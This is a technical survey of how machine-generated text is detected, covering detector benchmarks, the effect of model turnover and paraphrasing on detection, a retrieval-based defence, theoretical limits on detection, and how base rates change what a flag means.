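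The table shows the share of machine texts detected at that rate and the average perplexity of each generator's text, measured with GPT-2 XL. Human text had a perplexity of 21.2.

| Generator | Perplexity | GLTR | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 8.1 | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3 | 8.1 | 85.1% | 99.2% |
| ChatGPT | 9.3 | 81.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 9.8 | 81.6% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B Chat | 10.3 | 75.4% | 91.7% |
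| Cohere Chat | 11.6 | 67.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4 | 13.4 | 53.7% | 91.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9 | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Cohere | 23.7 | 54.2% | 94.8% |
| MPT 30B Chat | 56.3 | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| MPT 30B | 66.9 | 35.4% | 45.2% |
| All generators | 23.8 | 62.6% | 79.6% |

GLTR mostly did better on generators whose text was more predictable to GPT-2 XL. The rank correlation between the perplexity and GLTR columns is −0.81, where −1 would mean the two orders are exactly opposite. ChatGPT's text was much more predictable than human text and MPT's was much less predictable, which fits their detection rates of 81.4% and 35.4%.

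Perplexity does not explain two of the results. GPT-2's text had the lowest perplexity and came from the same model family as the detection model, yet GLTR detected a smaller share of it than of ChatGPT's. GLTR also detected over half of the texts by Cohere and MPT Chat, although their average perplexity was higher than that of human text. The averages combine texts generated with very different decoding strategies, as the results for the open models show.

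| Open models and decoding | GLTR, no penalty | GLTR, with penalty | Binoculars, no penalty | Binoculars, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, greedy | 99.6% | 56.9% | 99.9% | 62.3% |
| Base, untruncated sampling | 44.5% | 0.5% | 72.4% | 0.6% |
| Chat, greedy | 89.8% | 67.5% | 99.9% | 86.6% |
| Chat, untruncated sampling | 83.9% | 38.3% | 99.7% | 60.6% |

The signal reversed for base models sampled with the penalty, where both detectors flagged less than 1% of machine texts and 5% of human ones. GPT-2's 66.6% therefore averages texts that GLTR almost always detects with texts that it almost never detects.

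The penalty also distorts the comparison between generators, because the closed models did not use it. Without the penalized texts, GLTR averages 72% on the three open base models, 87% on the three open chat models and 67.5% on the three closed chat models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Cohere Chat). The penalty therefore accounts for much of MPT's low figure, but not for GPT-4's. GPT-4's text was on average more predictable than human writing, but not by enough for a count of top-ten words to separate the two. Binoculars caught 91.9% of the same GPT-4 texts, so they still contained a usable signal. Binoculars uses a different formula and newer detection models, and the comparison does not show which mattered more.

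Trained detectors were at least as uneven. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 output caught 96.3% of GPT-2 texts but 33.8% of GPT-4 texts. GPTZero, a commercial product, caught 38.8% of GPT-2 texts and 97.1% of GPT-4 texts. Overall, Binoculars did better than every freely available trained detector, and only Originality, another commercial product, did better than Binoculars, at 85.0%. Dugan and colleagues had not retrained any of the freely available detectors for the test.

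### Eight languages and the models of 2024 and 2025

RAID's generators date from 2023 or earlier, and all its texts are in English. In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 3.46 million texts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The machine texts come from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, and the human texts predate 2022. Unlike in RAID, the researchers also trained detectors on part of the collection. They fine-tuned two multilingual language models, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, and used the same texts to choose thresholds for the zero-shot detectors.

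The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 for machine texts and the F1 for human texts. On a balanced set, a detector that flags nothing has a macro F1 of 33.3%. The first three columns of figures use the threshold that worked best on the training texts, and the last column uses a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts.

| Detector | Familiar generators and languages | Unseen generators | Unseen languages | Familiar, 1% false positives |
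|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 67.2 | 66.1 | 63.6 | 39.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| Binoculars | 75.9 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 59.8 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| mDeBERTa, trained | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

If the last threshold worked as intended on the test texts, log-rank detected about 7% of the machine-generated texts, Binoculars about 30%, and the trained classifiers almost all. The zero-shot scores hardly changed on unseen generators, but only because they were already low.

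Zero-shot scores are at a disadvantage when a single threshold must cover eight languages and six kinds of text, because the normal range of scores for human writing differs among them. A trained classifier can learn to recognize a Russian novel, for example, and adjust for it. Zero-shot scores did poorly even on the English texts alone, where Tang and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 9.2% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, and log-likelihood 8.7%.

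Average scores across four detectors varied little by language, from 80.5% for Russian to 85.6% for Arabic. When Wu, Liu and colleagues fitted detectors on other languages and then applied them to Arabic, Chinese or Russian, the zero-shot methods lost about 17%, while mDeBERTa stayed above 95%. Reusing a threshold in another language can also increase false accusations. Tang and colleagues set a threshold for their score, CPD, to flag 5% of human texts in an English collection. On DetectRL-X, the same threshold flagged more than 5% of human texts in seven of the eight languages, including 11.8% in Spanish.

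Log-rank's performance can also vary widely among generators in a single language. *DetectZoo*, a 2026 toolkit that runs many detectors on the same texts, reports that Log-rank's AUROC on news is 0.98 for Llama 3 and 0.67 for GPT-4o. Fast-DetectGPT varies much less, at 1.00 and 0.92. Yet its macro F1 is only 54.2% in DetectRL-X, where GPT-4o is also one of the generators. A detector's result on a named generator evidently does not carry over to other prompts, texts and detection models.

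### What labelled examples add

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, compared the two approaches on academic writing. They had five models polish human-written papers, books and encyclopedia articles, then used Llama 2 7B to compute the zero-shot scores. The table gives the range of F1 scores across science and engineering, the humanities and the social sciences.

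| Detector | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR rank bands | 72–80% | 66–71% | 62–69% |
| Binoculars | 88–91% | 71–80% | 68–80% |
| RoBERTa, trained on these texts | 99% | 99% | 98–99% |
| ChatGPT detector, as released | 55–71% | 28–45% | 46–68% |

The last row shows another trained RoBERTa classifier, but its training texts were older ChatGPT answers. It did worse than the zero-shot scores in nearly every case. The advantage of trained detectors in these tests therefore comes from training on the same generators and kind of writing as in the test texts.

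Both zero-shot methods detected text from GPT-3.5 less well than text from Llama 3.1, even though GPT-3.5 is older, so a generator's age is a poor predictor of how well a rank-based detector will work. The good results for Llama 3.1 may be partly due to using a Llama model for detection, although Binoculars did equally well on text by Moonshot, a Chinese model from a different family.

The scores also failed to identify which model had written a text. Liu, Zhong and colleagues had detectors classify each text as written by a human or by one of the five generators. The zero-shot scores had F1 values between 12% and 28%, close to guessing, while the trained RoBERTa reached 82% to 89%. Someone who needs to know the generator to choose a threshold therefore cannot learn it from the score.

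*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) argues that a zero-shot detector is the wrong baseline for a new detector trained on a benchmark's own examples. On a collection of peer reviews, an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa substantially outperformed the specialized detector released with the collection. But the paper also found that when human writing comes from an unfamiliar field, strong fine-tuned detectors can label it machine-written with high confidence.

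### Model releases up to August 2026

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) covers the longest sequence of recent models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. Each version reduced the abstract to a list of points, then wrote a new abstract from the list. The versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, include OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, Alibaba's from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8, and four from Meta, ending with Muse-Glimmer. Eight of the OpenAI versions are reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering.

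At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed more than two thirds of the rewrites by every version. They ranked machine texts above human ones only modestly better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have made them reliable. They failed on GPT-4 as well as on its successors, so the result does not show that newer models are harder to detect. The main difficulty may be the task itself, because a rewritten abstract keeps the technical terms and findings of its human author, which a detection model ranks as unlikely whether a person or a machine wrote the sentences.

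The study includes no model from Anthropic or Google and no version of GPT-6. DetectRL-X covers only earlier models. Neither measures how log-rank, Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars performs on the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained RoBERTa classifiers on the rewrites, again allowing 1% false positives. When trained and tested on the same version, the classifiers caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. To simulate the arrival of a new model, they then tested each version with a classifier trained only on earlier versions from the same company. For 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, these classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

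Accuracy thus dropped suddenly at certain releases and did not decline steadily between them. Classifiers trained on an older model did not always fail on newer ones. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward, but one trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8. Classifiers trained on newer models could also fail on older ones, as those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

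Much of this pattern tracks differences in vocabulary. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of versions from how often each version used each word. The greater the distance, the less well a classifier trained on one version worked on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the vocabularies farthest from that of any predecessor. An institution could therefore use the vocabulary in a sample of a new model's rewrites to judge whether its detector needs retesting, although the correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures.

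Collecting examples of every version did not fully solve the problem. One approach ran all 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did. It caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on a mixture of all versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use, favoured the human authors even more strongly. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno found that it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human, the only result they counted as a miss. The company retired that version at the end of September 2026, shortly after the test, so the figures may not apply to its replacement.

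Another approach is to ask a frontier language model whether a text is machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the best closed models now match trained detectors and clearly outperform open models. Judging 1,000 documents cost $27 with OpenAI's Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1. The false positive rate rose on more recent articles, but nobody can verify who wrote those articles, so some may be machine-written.

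## Paraphrased text and the theoretical limit on detection

Most of the machine texts in the tests so far were unedited. In practice, a student may reword a few sentences by hand, an editor may run a draft through a second model, and a spammer may have a text rewritten to avoid detection. Rewording changes the word ranks that a histogram counts. It also raises the question of whether any detector could work if machine text resembled human text closely enough.

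### How rewording changes the ranks

Suppose the generator wrote "The dog chased the cat" and the detection model gives "cat" rank 1. Someone rewording the sentence picks a word with a similar meaning, such as "kitten", regardless of its rank. Since "cat" has rank 1, any replacement in that position has a worse rank. Most words from a generator that strongly favours likely words have rank 1, so single-word swaps almost always shift counts towards the tail of the histogram.

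Swapping a tenth of the words can be enough to evade detection. Text A, the invented machine text of 200 tokens, had a score of 0.74. If 10 yellow and 10 red words replace 20 of its 156 green ones, yellow rises to 22% and red to 9%. Then z = 3 − 1.10 − 1.80 − 0.30 = −0.20, and the score drops to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the text.

Scores that use probabilities have the same weakness. Guo and colleagues describe a swap as dividing a word's probability by some factor, which lowers its log probability by the logarithm of that factor. If "cat" had a probability of 0.50 and "kitten" has 0.01, the factor is 50, and the surprise at that position rises from 1 bit to 6.6. The replacement also changes the context for later words, so their ranks can rise or fall.

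A model that rewrites whole sentences generates new text token by token, usually from among its most probable tokens, so many of the new words may again rank near the top for the detection model. The rewrite replaces one generator's wording with another's, which does not necessarily make the text look more human.

### How much detectors lose

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same content in different words, and used it to rewrite 300-token passages generated by GPT-2 XL. At a false positive rate of 1%, DetectGPT detected 70.3% of the original passages, 28.7% after light rewriting and 4.6% after the heaviest. By an automatic measure of similarity,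 94% of the heaviest rewrites were at least as close in meaning to the originals as an average pair of human translations are to each other.

Dugan and colleagues used the same paraphraser on the much larger RAID collection, and in a separate test replaced some words with synonyms from BERT. The table gives the share of machine-generated texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

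| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Synonyms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Originality | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |

GLTR lost a quarter of its detections to paraphrasing and half to synonym swaps. Paraphrasing did not lower Binoculars' detection rate, but synonym swaps lowered it by 36 points. This fits how the two kinds of rewording work, since a swap puts an unexpected word into an otherwise unchanged sentence, while a paraphraser writes a new sentence that is also predictable.

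Two trained detectors did better on the rewritten texts. Dugan and colleagues suggest that this happened because GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 (on which DIPPER is built) and BERT date from the same period and were trained on similar data. Rewriting with T5 or BERT may therefore have made the texts more like those the RoBERTa detector was trained to recognize.

In other experiments, paraphrasing reversed the rank signal. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used a small T5 model to reword 1,000 news passages by GPT-2 Medium, sentence by sentence. Each passage was about 300 tokens long. These are the AUROCs before and after paraphrasing.

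| Detector | Original text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.868 | 0.277 |
| Average log-rank | 0.930 | 0.230 |
| Entropy | 0.617 | 0.916 |
| DetectGPT | 0.976 | 0.587 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 1.000 | 0.995 |

After paraphrasing, most machine texts scored as more human than the real news articles on both rank tests. Paraphrasing had made the text less predictable, which caused the rank tests to fail but improved the entropy test, because that test counts uncertainty as a sign of a machine. The effect was smaller on articles from the Kafkai writing service, where average rank fell from 0.860 to 0.719.

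These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, but Guo and colleagues tested seven zero-shot scores on scientific abstracts that GPT-5 wrote and then paraphrased. The paraphrasing lowered every score's AUROC by more than 0.10. Their own Uncertainty++ fell from 0.941 to 0.776 and Fast-DetectGPT from 0.817 to 0.645, while LRR ended at 0.491, no better than guessing. Paraphrases by Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lowered the AUROC of one score by only 0.03 but that of plain log-likelihood by 0.24, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5's paraphrases. A better paraphraser therefore does not do more damage to every score.

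GPT-5 both wrote and paraphrased the abstracts, so the rewritten versions were still entirely machine-written. One likely reason for the loss is that the detection model isn't given the original abstract, just as it isn't given a user's request, so it assigns lower probabilities to words that the original made predictable.

### Why a trained detector can keep working

An experiment from October 2026 seems to contradict these losses. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, to make machine texts sound more human. After three rounds of rewriting, a RoBERTa classifier still flagged 95% of them.

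Much of the difference comes from the kind of detector. In the tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, the same paraphrases that brought log-rank down to 0.230 left a RoBERTa classifier at 0.995. Such a classifier learns patterns of wording and sentence structure from many examples, and a few unexpected words do not erase them. Creanga and Dinu searched for single-word substitutions that would lower their detector's score and found none worth making for 49 of 50 texts, so the detector evidently relied on features spread over the whole text.

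Detection also depends on the paraphraser. Mistral-7B was not trained to avoid detection, and its rewrites were themselves chat-model output, which a classifier trained on such output can recognize. This can help rank-based scores too. Sadasivan and colleagues had Llama 2 7B paraphrase text written by the larger Llama 2 13B. At a false positive rate of 1%, log-rank detected 98% of the originals, 56% after one round of paraphrasing and 39% after five. On the GPT-2 news passages, it detected only 19% of the originals and 0.3% after paraphrasing by the small T5 model. The two tests used different generators, so the paraphraser may not explain the whole difference.

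Rewriting by a language model can also make human writing look machine-made. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) criticizes robustness tests that alter only the human or only the machine text, and cites an experiment in which GLTR's false positive rate rose from 6.8% to 40.9% after language models lightly edited human texts. A detector that still catches machine text after paraphrasing may therefore be detecting the paraphrasing tool, in which case it would also flag people who used that tool to polish their own work.

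The 95% in the Mistral experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because at the same default threshold the classifier flagged 76.3% of abstracts written by people. When Creanga and Dinu raised the threshold until no human text was flagged, the classifier caught only 1.2% of machine texts. They also report an AUROC of 1.000 for this classifier on scientific abstracts. The two results cannot both hold for the same texts, because an AUROC of 1.000 would mean that some threshold separates human and machine texts perfectly.

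They attribute the stronger machine signal to the more varied vocabulary that rewriting produced. The ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs in a text rose from 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.57 in human texts. But part of this increase is probably due to length, because a shorter text has less opportunity to repeat a verb. The rewrites contained only 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the machine originals and 62 in human texts.

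Other results show that rewriting can weaken trained detectors. Perrone and Romano cite a 2026 test on ChatGPT answers that had been translated, summarized or paraphrased without changing their content. Classifiers that were nearly perfect on the original answers lost about 12 to 13 points of accuracy. According to *Attacking Only Half the Data*, rewriting still defeats detectors when the paraphraser is built for that purpose. It cites one such model, trained with rewards for evading detection, that reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a false positive rate of 1%. It also claims that paraphrasing not designed to evade detection no longer has this effect. That may be true of strong trained detectors, but when Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 as an ordinary paraphraser, it weakened every zero-shot score they tried.

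### Searching a record of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on word statistics. The company running a language model stores all the model's output. To check a text, a program searches the store for the most similar output and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Paraphrasing changes the words but keeps most of the content, so a paraphrased answer should still resemble its source more than an unrelated human text does.

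In a test with 3,000 stored answers to general questions, the search caught 96% to 98% of heavily paraphrased answers by three models, at a false positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT caught at most 7.6% of the same texts. Checking for a watermark, a hidden preference for certain words that a provider builds into its model's output, caught 51% to 56%.

A real provider's store would be far larger, and the more texts it holds, the more likely it is that one of them resembles a human text. Krishna and colleagues therefore enlarged their store from 1 million to 15 million outputs, which is still small for a popular service. Detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-like passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for encyclopedia-like ones, which may be harder because many texts on Wikipedia subjects share the same facts and names. The search also did worse on short texts. It caught fewer than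 a quarter of paraphrases when given only 20 words, and its detection rate levelled off at around 50 words.

The approach has limits that better search cannot remove. It works only for models whose provider keeps a record of every answer and lets others query it, which excludes any open model that people run on their own computers. Keeping every answer also puts users' privacy at risk, because repeated queries could reveal what the model has written for others.

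Sadasivan and colleagues found that after DIPPER had paraphrased texts five times in a row, the search caught fewer than about 60% of them, though human raters also judged that the fifth round preserved the content less well. They also found that a store can produce false accusations. If anyone has the model paraphrase a student's essay, the paraphrase goes into the store, and the student's original then matches it. In their experiment, the search flagged the human originals every time.

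### An upper bound for every detector

The experiments show how particular detectors fail, but someone might still build a better one. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore derived a limit on how well any detector could do, based on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here those of human and machine text. It is the largest amount by which any rule for flagging texts can make the share of machine texts flagged exceed the share of human texts flagged. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

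For a finite list of outcomes, total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose a machine continues "The dog chased the" with cat, ball, car, squirrel and moon at probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, and people use the same words at 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. The differences are 0.10, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.05, so TV is 0.10. The best rule is to flag sentences that end in "cat", which flags 50% of machine sentences and 40% of human ones.

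By definition, then, no threshold can give a true positive rate that exceeds the false positive rate by more than TV. The true positive rate also cannot exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that satisfies both conditions gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595. With TV at 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875. The table also gives the highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and the lowest possible share of wrong verdicts when half the texts are machine-written. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) puts this share at (1 − TV)/2.

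| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Lowest share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 5.5% |

The third column is more demanding. A school that wants to catch 90% of machine essays while accusing 1% of honest students needs a TV of at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of writing must hardly overlap. Even where the limit on AUROC is 0.875, a detector that accuses 1% of honest students would miss about half the machine essays.

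Even the best detector can fall short of the upper bound. In the dog example, the best detector scores a sentence by how much more likely the machine is than a person to write it, and its AUROC is about 0.57, below the bound of 0.595. In general, TV alone only places the best AUROC between 1/2 + TV/2 and the upper bound.

The theorem also helps explain why paraphrasing had such mixed effects. Paraphrasing only the machine texts changes their distribution, which may move closer to human writing or farther from it. A paraphraser with a conspicuous style of its own can increase TV and give detectors more signal, as may have happened for Originality in RAID. But if people run their own writing through the same paraphraser, both distributions undergo the same process, which can never increase the TV between them.

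Krishna and colleagues argue that the bound does not apply to their search of stored outputs, because the search would work even if a model wrote exactly like a person. The proof covers detectors that use only the text, whereas the search also uses a record of what the model has written. An ordinary 300-word passage could have come from a person or a model, but finding the same words in the record is strong evidence that the model produced it.

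### What longer and more numerous texts add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion. The total variation distance (TV) can be large for many texts taken together even when it is small for one. For example, someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts, and a difference too slight to be useful in one post becomes detectable across all of them.

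Suppose a feature appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones, and is the only information a detector has. For a single post, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.10. If an account's posts are independent and either all machine-written or all human-written, the detector can count how many contain the feature and flag the account if more than half do.

| Number of posts | TV for the whole set | Highest AUROC |
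|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 101 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 401 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC ε grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log (1/(1 − ε))

where TV is the distance for one sample. Halving the distance thus quadruples the number of samples. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the requirement grows but does not tell a user how many posts to collect.

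Independence is a strong assumption, because posts from one account often concern the same subject or repeat the same phrases, and ten copies of one post contain no more evidence than one. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent texts by adding terms that grow with the size of each group of related texts and with how strongly those texts are related. The conclusion still holds, but detection requires more texts. The sentences of a single essay are more closely related than separate posts are, so lengthening one essay probably helps less than the table suggests.

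Their experiments also showed that detection improved with more text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two news or encyclopedia texts from the same kind of source together instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered a RoBERTa detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts.

They also estimated, less convincingly, that the best detector's AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.97 if it compares six-word sequences instead of single words. With only about 500 passages of each kind, most six-word sequences would occur just once, so two sets of human passages would also seem to have almost nothing in common. Some of the apparent distance may therefore reflect the small sample.

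The reply is strongest for accounts, websites and campaigns that produce a lot of text. It offers little to a teacher with one essay, who cannot ask for 400 independent ones by the same author under the same conditions. It also assumes that one source wrote everything in the set. If a person writes half the posts and a model writes the rest, the average lies between the two distributions, so the difference to detect is smaller.

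### Are models converging on human writing?

The bound holds mathematically for any two distributions. Using it to predict the future of detection also requires the premise that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption and offer two experiments in support.

In the first experiment, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second experiment, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text OpenAI had trained it on. There are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group each token belonged to. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models.

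Neither experiment provides much evidence about current assistants. Merging thousands of words into five groups can hide differences but not create them, so the estimates are at best lower limits on the true distance, which need not fall when they do. GPT-2 is also a base model, without the chat tuning that makes an assistant's text more predictable.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* defends the premise on more general grounds. It describes convergence on human text as the intended goal of training and detection as a passing phase. The argument uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits TV by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here between human and machine text:

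TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Here KL is measured in nats rather than bits. Training a base model reduces this divergence, and if training brings it close to 0, TV must eventually shrink too.

But "close" is a strict requirement for a whole text, because the divergences at successive tokens add up. This inequality guarantees a TV of at most 0.1 only if KL is no more than 0.02 for the entire text, or an average of 0.0001 per token in a text of 200 tokens. With a divergence of 0.01 per token, the total is 2 and the inequality gives a limit of 1, which TV can never exceed anyway. A model's word probabilities can therefore be almost right at each token and still leave enough small differences for a detector to find over a few paragraphs.

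Measurements on existing models also suggest that machine text has not yet converged with human text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found machine text significantly more predictable than human writing, though only for GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) represented texts as points in space and found an average distance of 0.30 between machine texts, 0.47 between human texts and 1.60 between the two groups. These distances depend on how the researchers convert text into numbers and cannot be translated into a value of TV, but they suggest that machine texts cluster more tightly than human texts.

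The theorem allows a more direct check, because any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate is a lower limit on TV. The classifiers that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on rewritten scientific abstracts caught a median of 99.9% of such abstracts at a false positive rate of 1%. TV for those abstracts was therefore at least 0.989, apart from sampling error. The models included releases up to August 2026. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because the detector may have missed differences that exist.

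These figures are for models writing in their usual style. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to a model trained to imitate a particular group of people. Such a model could match that group's writing much more closely than a general assistant matches human writing as a whole.

Human writing as a whole may be the wrong comparison. In their survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) object to treating it as one "monolithic" distribution. A model could match the average of all writers and still differ clearly from each of them. A teacher can use that difference by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work, but a detector given one anonymous text has no earlier work to compare it with.

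The gap can also close because human writing becomes more like machine text. Geng and Poibeau (2025) note in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that people edit machine drafts and that models subtly influence how their users write. If people adopt the phrases of chat assistants, TV falls even if the models don't change. It also becomes less clear what counts as machine-generated text, since researchers have no agreed definition that settles how to classify a heavily edited draft.

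### The lower ceiling of a rank histogram

The limit on detectors that use only a rank histogram can't be higher than the limit on detectors in general. TV is the largest difference any rule can achieve between the rates at which it flags machine text and human text. Every rule that uses the histogram is also a rule about the text, because the text and the detection model determine the histogram. But many rules about the text, such as one that looks for a particular phrase, can't be applied to the histogram alone. The best histogram rule therefore can't beat the best rule that uses the full text. This is an example of the data processing inequality, which Chakraborty and colleagues also use to show that extra samples never reduce TV.

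The two ceilings are equal only if the information the histogram discards would not have helped detection. In the dog example, suppose the machine's probabilities are still 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, but people choose "ball" 15% of the time and "car" 25%, and otherwise match the machine. The TV between the two distributions is 0.10. A histogram with one band for rank 1 and another for ranks 2 to 5 has 50% in each band for both the machine and people, so its TV is 0 and its best possible AUROC is 0.5.

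Tests by Ippolito and colleagues suggest how large the loss can be in practice. On text generated by GPT-2 Large with top-p sampling, fine-tuned BERT had an AUROC of 0.89, which by the bound requires a TV of at least 0.53. Logistic regression on the four-band histogram had an AUROC of 0.56 on the same kind of text. A better classifier might have extracted more from the histogram, but the text clearly contained evidence that the regression did not use.

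A generator can therefore evade a rank-histogram detector without writing like a person, provided it uses each band of ranks about as often as people do. Changing the sampling settings or rewording the text can achieve this while leaving the generator's characteristic phrases in place. If the histograms of human and machine writing have the same distribution, collecting more texts does not help the detector. The argument of Chakraborty and colleagues relies on a difference that accumulates across texts, and in this case there is none.

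## What a positive result means for a single text

A teacher or editor with a flagged text wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. Companies and researchers usually report accuracy or error rates, which don't give that probability. A false positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags 5% of human-written texts, not that 95% of its flags are right. How often a flag is right also depends on what share of the tested texts are machine-written.

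### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The share of machine-written texts among all those tested is the base rate, b. Bayes' rule combines it with the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR):

chance that a flagged text is machine-written = TPR × b / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

In the RAID comparison, GLTR detected 62.6% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%. If a school ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag about 63 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 human essays, so only 58.2% of the flagged essays would be machine-written. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and for a false positive rate of 0.5%.

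| Base rate | Accuracy, 5% FPR | Flags that are right, 5% FPR | Flags that are right, 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.8% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 91.8% | 58.2% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 94.7% | 11.2% | 55.8% |

Accuracy rises down the table, but a flagged text becomes less likely to be machine-generated. When nearly all the texts are human, most verdicts are correct simply because the detector does not flag most human texts.

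The last column assumes that the detector still catches 62.6% of machine texts, but a stricter threshold would usually catch fewer. If the true positive rate dropped to 20%, 81.6% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 10%, and 28.8% at a base rate of 1%.

In odds form, the same rule is that a flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by TPR/FPR, which is 12.5 for GLTR in RAID and would be 125 at a false positive rate of 0.5%. A school that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a missed machine essay should accuse a student only if the probability that a machine wrote the essay is above 95%. With a factor of 12.5, a flag raises the probability above 95% only if it was already at least about 60% before the test, compared with about 13% for a factor of 125.

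The base rate is usually unknown. Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity* (2026) cites College Board research in which college faculty estimated that nearly three quarters of students use AI to write papers or essays. That estimate counts students who use AI rather than essays written by a machine. The relevant base rate for a single text is the share of machine-written texts among similar texts produced under similar conditions, which is presumably higher for homework than for essays handwritten in an exam hall.

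Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports a false positive rate of 9.24% for a competitor, Originality, and notes that most flags would be wrong where people write the vast majority of documents. Even if Originality caught every machine-written text, most of its flags would be wrong if fewer than about 8.5% of the documents were machine-written.

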